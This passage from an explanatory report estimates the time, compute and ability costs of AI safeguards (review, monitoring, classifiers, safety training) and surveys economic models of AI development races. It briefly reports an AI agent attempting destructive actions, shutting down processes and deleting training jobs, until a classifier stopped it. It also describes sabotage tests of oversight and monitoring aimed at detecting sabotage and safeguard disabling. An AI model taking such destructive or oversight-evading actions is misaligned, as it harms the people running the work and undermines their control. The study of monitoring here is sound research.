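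Reviewers may also become less thorough as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they made 22% fewer comments on specific lines, and their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. The paper's explanation is that, as workloads grew, changes waited longer and reviewers spent less effort on each one.

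The authors ruled out some other explanations, since approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects and the agents' changes did not get smaller. But reviewers might have learned which changes they could safely trust, and the authors did not count the faults that reviewers let through. The result does not necessarily contradict the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that projects now review more of their agents' changes, because a project can review a larger share of its changes while giving each one less attention.

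None of these trials compared the same reviewers with and without AI help, so they cannot show how many more faults reviewers would find with it or how much time it would save.

### Why the delay from safety review is unknown

Anthropic's bottleneck is in code review as a whole. A software company would review its code even if AI posed no special danger, because bugs annoy customers and waste money. Safety checks account only for the extra time the company spends on review because of the risk of harm.

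That extra time is hard to isolate because one review can serve several purposes. An engineer who reviews a change to a training program may look for errors, wasted compute and security holes. If a 30-minute review includes five minutes on questions that matter only for safety, dropping those questions would save five minutes of staff time, but the project would finish sooner only if the review was holding it up.

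Anthropic's figures on permission requests come closer to isolating the effect of a safety check, since these requests exist mainly to prevent harm. Among business customers that adopted the classifier, users who let it replace manual approval completed about 25% more pull requests. But Anthropic did not assign customers to the classifier at random, and those who chose it may already have been more productive. More pull requests also may not mean more progress. The figure compares a human check with an automated one, so it does not measure how much having any check slows work.

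OpenAI's report shows how new security restrictions changed its use of compute in the summer of 2026. Those restrictions moved work into more tightly controlled environments, so their effect is weak evidence of how long people spend reading and approving changes.

Any estimate would also have to subtract the time checks save. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of programs and to delete jobs training models on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A log of review times would record the seconds this check took but not the work it saved.

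### Measures that could fill the gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and how this affects oversight. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and it includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, and the oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight the company carries out. A company can have enough capacity and still leave a gap if it decides checking costs too much.

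A company could measure oversight by using software to record how researchers divide their time, including how long they spend reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately feasible, though staff may object to the intrusion. The records would show whether reviewing hours had risen along with the amount of AI-written code, but not how hard people were concentrating, which matters given how badly the testers in Anthropic's trial did after 50 requests.

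A company could also re-examine a random sample of AI-written work and record which pieces had defects, how serious they were, when someone found them and what kind of human review each piece had received. Chan and colleagues rank this among the more difficult measures, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in a research result. Such a record would still be much more informative than an approval rate. But staff tend to review the riskiest work most closely, so heavily reviewed code could have more defects than other code even if the reviews were working well.

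Another proposal is to test oversight directly. The company would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment or hide a security hole in code, inside a sealed-off copy of the normal working environment, and count how often its checks caught the attempt. Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands was similar, but it used hired testers rather than the staff and systems that guard Anthropic's own research. Such a test doesn't measure how likely an AI system is to attempt sabotage, so Chan and colleagues also suggest counting real incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research.

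The company could start with two easier records: a list of the actions AI systems may take without human approval, and a staff survey on how far AI had influenced major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. If the list grew, it would show that human review had shrunk even if the company's published rules had not changed.

Much of this information is sensitive. Defect rates could embarrass a company, and records of major decisions could reveal its strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the measures, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals.

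None of the 14 measures records how long finished work waits for approval. To measure this, a company would need to log when each change was ready, when a reviewer opened it and when each required check ended, labelling safety checks separately. If a change passed its quality review on Monday afternoon and its safety review on Wednesday afternoon, the safety check delayed it by up to two days. The company would then need to check whether anything had been waiting for that change. It could also randomly assign some low-risk changes to either the usual safety review or a lighter one, then compare how quickly each group moved and how many faults got through.

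## Published costs in compute and ability

Developers have published more about the compute their safeguards use than about the time people spend on them. Most of these figures are percentages of a total that the developer keeps private, so estimating a delay from one requires several assumptions.

### OpenAI's 20% estimate

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% of the inference compute it covered. The company had just expanded the system, which had previously focused on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI had not monitored some runs in which models used tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the model that may have critical cyber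 capabilities, it requires monitoring for all inference with tools.

By October the system had four automated layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes (detectors that inspect a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

The compute needed probably varies between workloads partly because the lighter layers pass some kinds of activity on to the heavier ones more often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a two-layer filter at Anthropic. The first layer used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If running the second layer on everything would take 100 units of compute, the combination takes 33 + 10 = 43. If the first layer passed on half the traffic, the total would be 33 +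 50 = 83, almost twice as much. A model taking a hacking test would presumably trigger the second layer far more often than a model practising mathematics.

To see what 20% could mean for speed, suppose that a developer has a fixed amount of compute and monitors everything it does. Each 100 units of work now need 120 units of compute, so the developer can do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much work as before. If its compute doubles every six months, it will soon have enough extra chips to make up the difference:

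lag = 6 months × log₂(1.2) ≈ 1.6 months

The lag stays the same over time, so a year later the developer is still 1.6 months behind where it would have been without monitoring. If the overhead rose from 20% to 40%, the lag would grow to 2.9 months.

A six-month doubling time matches the recent growth in OpenAI's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If computing power tripled in a year instead, a 20% overhead would cause a lag of about two months.

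The assumption that monitoring covers everything is much less realistic. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute is under monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The lag shrinks quickly as the share falls:

| Share of work under monitoring | Work possible with the same compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 1.6 months |
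| 50% | 91% | 0.8 months |
| 30% | 94% | 0.5 months |
| 10% | 98% | 0.2 months |

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and running models for users. If that was still true in August 2026, and monitoring applied only to research, the lag was at most about 0.8 months. It was probably shorter, because some research compute goes to work other than inference with tools.

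These lags also assume that progress depends only on compute and that the monitoring takes chips away from research. A company could instead buy more chips or serve fewer customers. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, but the cost could still reduce profit or research.

The 20% also excludes isolation, engineers' time and work that had to stop. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into higher-security environments, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The security requirements took far more compute away from Astra than monitoring could have, at least in that week.

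### Filters on deployed models

A filter checks users' requests and a model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic mainly uses them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

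*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that the added compute and refusals made the system less practical to deploy. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% added compute and a refusal rate of 0.05%.

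The cost rose before it fell. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions:

| Version | Compute, relative to the earlier system | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate filters for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that checks requests and answers together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter first, then an expensive one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
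| A probe first, then a filter and the probe together for suspicious exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last version uses little compute because the probe reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the separate filter. If the earlier system used compute equal to 23.7% of the model's, 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's "roughly 1%". That figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same filter would add a larger percentage to a small model's compute.

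The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the earlier type of system, it refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.38% also comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The 0.05% counts all refused requests, including any that were really asking for dangerous help, so the share of wrongly refused requests could be lower.

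Some users can face a much higher rate than the average of 0.05%, or 500 requests in every million. A chemist, for example, is more likely than a novelist to ask a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one. In tests of individual filters, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

For a developer that uses half its compute to serve customers, cutting the filter overhead from 23.7% to 1% would shorten the lag from about a month to a little over a day. This assumes that the filters cover all customer traffic and take their compute from research, and again that compute doubles every six months. The final version was also the hardest of the four to defeat in red teaming, so safeguards can be made to use much less compute without becoming weaker.

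OpenAI's monitoring may come to need less compute in the same way, but it is harder to do than Anthropic's filtering. The filters screen conversations for a few kinds of dangerous information, whereas the monitoring has to detect unauthorised access, data theft, sabotage and attempts to disable safeguards, sometimes over long sequences of actions. OpenAI could also extend the monitoring to more work, which could raise the total compute used even if monitoring each task took less.

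### Whether safety training lowers ability

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid other harmful behaviour. Researchers call any resulting loss of ability an alignment tax. They measure it by testing the same model before and after the training.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used people's ratings of answers to train GPT-3, a model from 2020, to be more helpful, truthful and harmless. Its scores then fell on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original training text back in made these drops much smaller. Training the largest model on human ratings took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 itself.

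The loss also depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered small models' scores on many tests. Their two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), scored as well as before or better.

Those models are long obsolete. Newer reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and training one to refuse immediately might also teach it to reason less. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on two kinds of safety examples. Training on short refusals with no real reasoning cut the rate of harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%, but it also cut average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests from 63% to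 32%. Training on examples that included reasoning reduced accuracy only to 56%, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31% of the time.

Better training data can avoid most of the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu and colleagues trained open reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, each with written reasoning about the relevant safety rules. Safety scores improved by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%.

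Both studies added a short course of safety training to a finished open model. A frontier developer can combine safety training with training in mathematics and programming, and so correct a loss of ability before release. To measure any remaining loss, the developer would have to train a second version of the same model without the safety training and publish both sets of scores. No reliable figure exists for how much safety training reduces the ability of today's frontier models. The open-model results suggest that the loss can be small, but only if the developer is careful about the method.

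### Safety research as a budget item

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to safety research. The compute was for its new Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 remaining members. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

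Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The accounts agree that OpenAI fell far short of its pledge.

It is harder to say how far short OpenAI fell, because nobody had defined how to count the 20%. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The pledge also referred to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips, or 1.2% of the 2025 figure. The pledge may have been larger if "secured" included chips that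 OpenAI had ordered but was not yet using. Even so, the company could have kept its promise while safety research received a shrinking share of its compute.

The shortfall fits the claim that competition erodes safety work but does not prove it. Former staff accused OpenAI of putting product launches first, and companies can launch products in response to rivals. Internal politics is another possible explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. None of them linked a refused request to a competitor's plans.

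No reliable public figure exists for the share of compute, staff or money that any frontier developer spends on safety research in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research but gave no amount. Its 20% estimate for monitoring is unrelated to the 20% it pledged in 2023. When an economic model of an AI race assumes a particular safety share, there is no good measurement to check that share against.

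Published research provides a rough substitute. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety and other work, based on their titles. Safety's share had been rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

These trends are weak evidence about budgets. A blog post that took a week counts as much as a project that took a year, and a title can be a poor guide to a paper's content. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* acknowledges that posts on a company's website and papers in an index are different kinds of items. The count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research, and this may explain part of its apparent decline. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated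 to language models, which lowers safety's share of its output.

Secrecy may distort the count even more. Companies withhold much of the research that makes their best models stronger, but have less reason to withhold safety research. If a company completed 10 safety projects and 90 others, and published all of the safety projects but only 10 of the others, safety would make up half of its publications but a tenth of its projects.

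### Whether safeguards pay for themselves

Some safeguards have benefits that offset part or all of the compute they use or the ability they take away. Training on human ratings, for example, makes models more useful as well as less harmful. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training took a trivial amount of compute compared with that gain.

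But much of that benefit came from teaching the model to follow instructions, which a company would want to do even if it did not care about safety. Competition would encourage this training. Companies would probably face pressure to cut mainly the safeguards that customers do not notice, such as monitoring inside a research cluster.

Filters can be worth their overhead when they make a release possible. If a company's safety framework forbids it to sell a dangerous model without them, a 1% overhead is small compared with the benefit of being able to sell the model. This applies only while the rule is binding. A rival with no such rule can sell a similar model without filters, and a company that rewrites its own rule no longer needs them to be allowed to sell.

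Customer trust could be worth much more than 1% of running costs, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of its value to a frontier developer. Sales figures cannot show this value, because customers also choose a model for its ability, price and speed. Customers notice wrongful refusals much more easily than they can judge a system's safety, so a filter can drive some customers away as well as reassure others.

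The saving from preventing incidents is easier to quantify, at least for compute. If a developer has 30% of its work under monitoring, the monitoring uses 6 of every 106 units of compute, or about three weeks of the developer's total compute each year. To save as much compute as it uses, monitoring would have to prevent incidents that would otherwise waste that amount each year.

After the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unmonitored model, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked the workloads one at a time, and in mid-August a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Pausing a project does not waste all its chips if other projects can use them, as happened when Astra's allocation fell. OpenAI has not published the total loss, and it is uncertain whether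 monitoring would have caught the breach in time.

A calculation like this counts only the developer's losses. The breach also affected Hugging Face, and a more serious one could harm people who have no dealings with either company. Unless the law makes the developer pay for that harm, a safeguard can save society much more than it costs and still lose money for the company that runs it.

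## Economic models of an AI race

When a disaster would mostly harm other people, a company has reason to take more risk than society would want, even if it has no competitors. Economists use models of an AI race to study how rivals change that incentive. In most of these models, each lab chooses how fast or how carefully to work, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could gain by changing only its own.

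### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A fast lab has an 80% chance of beating a careful one. Going fast can also cause a disaster, after which neither lab gets anything.

Suppose the risk of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing is 10% if one lab goes fast and 20% if both do. If both are careful, each expects to earn 50. If only one goes fast, it expects 90% of 80, or 72, while the careful lab expects 90% of 20, or 18. If both go fast, each expects 80% of 50, or 40. Going fast therefore raises a lab's expected earnings from 50 to 72 if its rival is careful, and from 18 to 40 if its rival is fast. Both labs go fast and expect 40 each, although they would expect 50 each if both were careful.

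Higher risks change the result:

| Disaster risk (one fast, both fast) | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | 50 | 72 | 18 | 40 | Both race |
| 40%, 60% | 50 | 48 | 12 | 20 | Both race or both hold back |
| 40%, 80% | 50 | 48 | 12 | 10 | Both hold back |

If the risk of disaster is 40% when one lab races and 60% when both do, each lab does best by matching the other's speed. Both would prefer to hold back together, but whether they do depends on what each expects of the other. If the risk when both race is 80% instead, a lab does better by staying careful even against a fast rival, because joining the race would double the risk of disaster.

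Even a high risk will not stop a race if a second fast lab adds little to it. If the risk were 40% with either one or two fast labs, a lab facing a fast rival would have an expected payoff of 30 from racing and 12 from holding back. The advantage of speed matters just as much. In the first row of the table, if a fast lab's chance of beating a careful one were 55% instead of 80%, the expected payoff from racing against a careful rival would fall from 72 to 49.5, and both labs would hold back.

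### The number of teams, hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

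A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same level of safety. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *es*, so it gains ε*es*/μ. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and its success in that race is now less likely by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when:

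s = μ / (en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams and more hostility raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because differences in capability then matter more than the speed a team can gain by cutting safeguards.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

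| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The paper's most surprising result is that information can be harmful. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the hostility level *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With full hostility and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take every precaution and still win.

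There are exceptions. Adding teams lowers the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and μ is large, because only weak teams then cut safeguards, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When hostility and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose hostility is 0.8, the pledge covers half the prize, and the teams consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, effective hostility falls to 0.5, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.375 to 0.6. The pledge has to be credible, but a company that had just won such a prize might be powerful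 enough to break it.

The length of the race also affects whether developers take precautions. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. In a short race for a large prize, if skipping precautions makes development 50% faster, developers skip them unless the risk of a ruinous setback exceeds about 78%. Below 33%, developers are also better off if everyone skips them, so their individual and collective interests conflict between 33% and 78%. This comparison counts only the developers' own payoffs, which leave out most of the public. In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and safe strategies do much better.

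### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

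When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A change to the two-lab game shows how this can happen. Suppose each lab loses 70 in a disaster instead of ending up with nothing, and the risk of disaster is 40% with one fast lab and 45% with two. A careful lab facing a fast rival expects to lose 16, because it may suffer the disaster anyway and has little chance of winning the prize. If it races too, it expects to lose only 4.

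In its account of the research, the University of Chicago's public policy school notes that this could help explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and still invest billions (UChicago Harris, 2026). If a rule bound every firm, none would have to choose between racing and falling behind. Tan's *The Suicide Region* uses a model of a race with existential risk to examine why the United States and China are both accelerating AI investment while acknowledging that it could lead to global catastrophe.

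In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can increase both its safety work and its speed. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Restricting access to chips could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms.

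Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, reached a different condition by treating compute as something developers buy. More compute spent on safety makes a system safer, but higher performance makes it harder to keep safe. The strength of that second effect is θ. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety if:

θ > α / β

Here α measures how well safety work scales with compute, and β does the same for performance. Suppose both are 0.5, so that each kind of work produces twice as much with four times the compute. If a developer doubles the compute it uses for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5 but fall by about 16% when θ is 1.5. To stay equally safe when θ is 1.5, it would have to increase its compute for safety faster than its compute for performance.

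Subsidising one developer can also raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy could lower safety, for instance by helping a weaker developer catch up and so making the race closer. A very large subsidy could make a disaster extremely unlikely, because the favoured developer would be so far ahead that it could put most of its effort into safety. Subsidising a developer that cares slightly more about safety than its rivals often made the outcome worse, while subsidising one that cares much more usually helped.

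### Early release and waiting for a rival

Competition can also change when a company releases a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI product now or test it first and perhaps release it later. Testing may miss a fault, but release reveals whether the product is safe. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the company withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

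Suppose there is a 25% chance that two companies' products share a dangerous fault, which testing during the first of two periods would certainly find. If the products are safe, the market is worth 100 in each period. If they are released with the fault, liability is 400. Companies that release together split the market and any liability equally. If both wait for the test results, each expects to earn 37.5. But if a company that releases first keeps 90% of the market in the second period, it can expect 42.5 by releasing early alone. Its rival would then expect 7.5 from waiting and 25 from also releasing early. The result is a race to the bottom in which both skip the test and expect 25 each, less than if both had waited.

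Now suppose that testing reveals nothing, liability is 500 and the first company keeps only 60% of the market. If both companies released early, each would expect to earn 12.5. But a company that waits for its rival to release can learn whether the product is safe, and it expects to earn 30, while a company that releases alone expects to lose 5. Neither company releases first, so competition delays the product.

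Choi and colleagues found that when tests are imperfect and products are only partly alike, the effect of competition depends on the level of risk. At lower risk, competition causes a race to the bottom. At higher risk, too few companies release early, because each would rather learn from the other. When the risk is higher still, no company releases early, with or without competition. Some races to the bottom depend on "fear of missing out", where a company releases early only because it expects its rival to.

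Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause does not fully solve this problem. By the paper's formula, if consumers gain $1.50 for every $1 of profit from a safe product, a single company has the right incentive when it is liable for 40% of the total harm. With two companies, each may still release its product too soon because of the advantage of going first.

### Pacing and hidden capabilities

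Real developers can watch their rivals and change speed, but most of the models so far do not allow this. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. The firms risk a disaster, which would end all their profits, only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. They can avoid that risk by pacing, or advancing no faster than safety research.

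To see how this works, suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60% a year and lowers its rival's at 40%. Safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year, compared with 10% if both pace. Pacing together therefore sacrifices 10 points of growth. A firm that slows down while its rival races sacrifices 30 points, because its own progress adds 30% a year instead of 60%. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, these two figures divide the possibilities into three regions:

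| Rate of disaster while ahead of safety | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Racing |
| 10–30% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 30% a year | Pacing |

In the middle region, as in the two-lab game with risks of 40% and 60%, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither gains by slowing down if the other races. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, because firms then give up less by staying within safe limits. Pacing may still fail if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing despite the danger.

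Pacing in the middle region also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. A firm may use its most advanced model internally for months before the public learns of it. If this lag is six months and safety advances at half the speed of unrestrained development, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing breaks down if the lag exceeds a certain limit. This limit doesn't matter at very low risk, where firms race even without a lag, or at high risk, where pacing can continue however long the lag is. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag, so firms may benefit from letting them report on internal progress.

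Transparency has a drawback in another model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which assumes that a firm that stops developing can never restart. If news of a stop spreads slowly, or each firm thinks its rival may never stop, both can keep racing until disaster strikes. Large enough improvements in detection make it easier for both firms to stop, but a moderate improvement can make it harder, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

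### How much faster competition makes the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and an agreed pace. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its compute between research on stronger models, safety research (which gets 5%) and serving customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

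| | Compute for research on stronger models | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. A share of 0.06% would not completely halt the research, because the model assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months, compute would be about 2,900 times its starting level, and 0.06% of that would be more than three times what a racing lab used for this research at the start.

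Racing labs go faster for two reasons besides wanting the profits sooner. Each lab ignores the harm its speed does to the other two, and going faster improves its chance of winning the prize at their expense. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it would lower cumulative hazard (the total danger over the period) by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the same delay only if it would lower cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083.

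In the model, requiring more safety research helps much less than slowing down. If every lab has to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. One reason is that safety research has diminishing returns. Half of all safety learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so a fivefold increase in that share produces knowledge only 1.6 times as fast.

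The labs also respond by racing harder, because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous. They raise their research share from 50% to 75% and finish in about 16 months instead of 18, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Without that response, the model's equations give a probability of about 46%. With the same 25% safety share under a common rule, the probability is 4.1%.

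Gan uses this result to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from being first. Audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work, but the 25% example suggests this effect is limited. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel out roughly 26–34% of the benefit. The model does not estimate how well the accord's monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour, so it could leave out an important benefit.

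The figures of 18 and 69 months depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into research on stronger models, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but gives no evidence that the real contest is that strong. If the contest were half as strong, the labs would put 8% of their compute into this research and take 29 months.

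The benefit of a common rule also depends on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If that probability is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12%, half of compute is not the labs' best choice at any contest strength in the model. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5–10%, although those estimates were not for this scenario.

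The labs in the model also gain nothing from serving customers. When they spend 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on research, none is left for customers. A real company that did this would lose the income that pays for its chips, so the model may exaggerate how much labs would speed up in response to a safety requirement.

### Why the models disagree

In most of the models, more competitors make a race more dangerous, with exceptions such as the one Armstrong and colleagues found for teams that know only their own capabilities. The results vary more for open publication, extra resources and restraint by one lab, largely because the models differ in their assumptions about what labs can do.

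In Gan's model, complete and immediate publication of research slows labs to the same pace as a common rule would. Every discovery helps all labs equally, so no lab can get ahead, and each bears the full danger that its research adds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information makes the race more dangerous, but the teams learn only how capable their rivals are and gain none of that capability. They also choose their level of safety only once and cannot respond to what others do, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a firm can punish a rival that speeds up. Jensen and colleagues cite a later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

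Real publication would probably fall short of Gan's ideal. A lab can publish late, keep its best ideas private or help foreign rivals outside the arrangement. If publication also made products more alike, it could encourage early release, based on the model by Choi and colleagues. When one product is safe only if the other is, a company that releases first can expect to face a rival later, so it gains more by securing its market share early.

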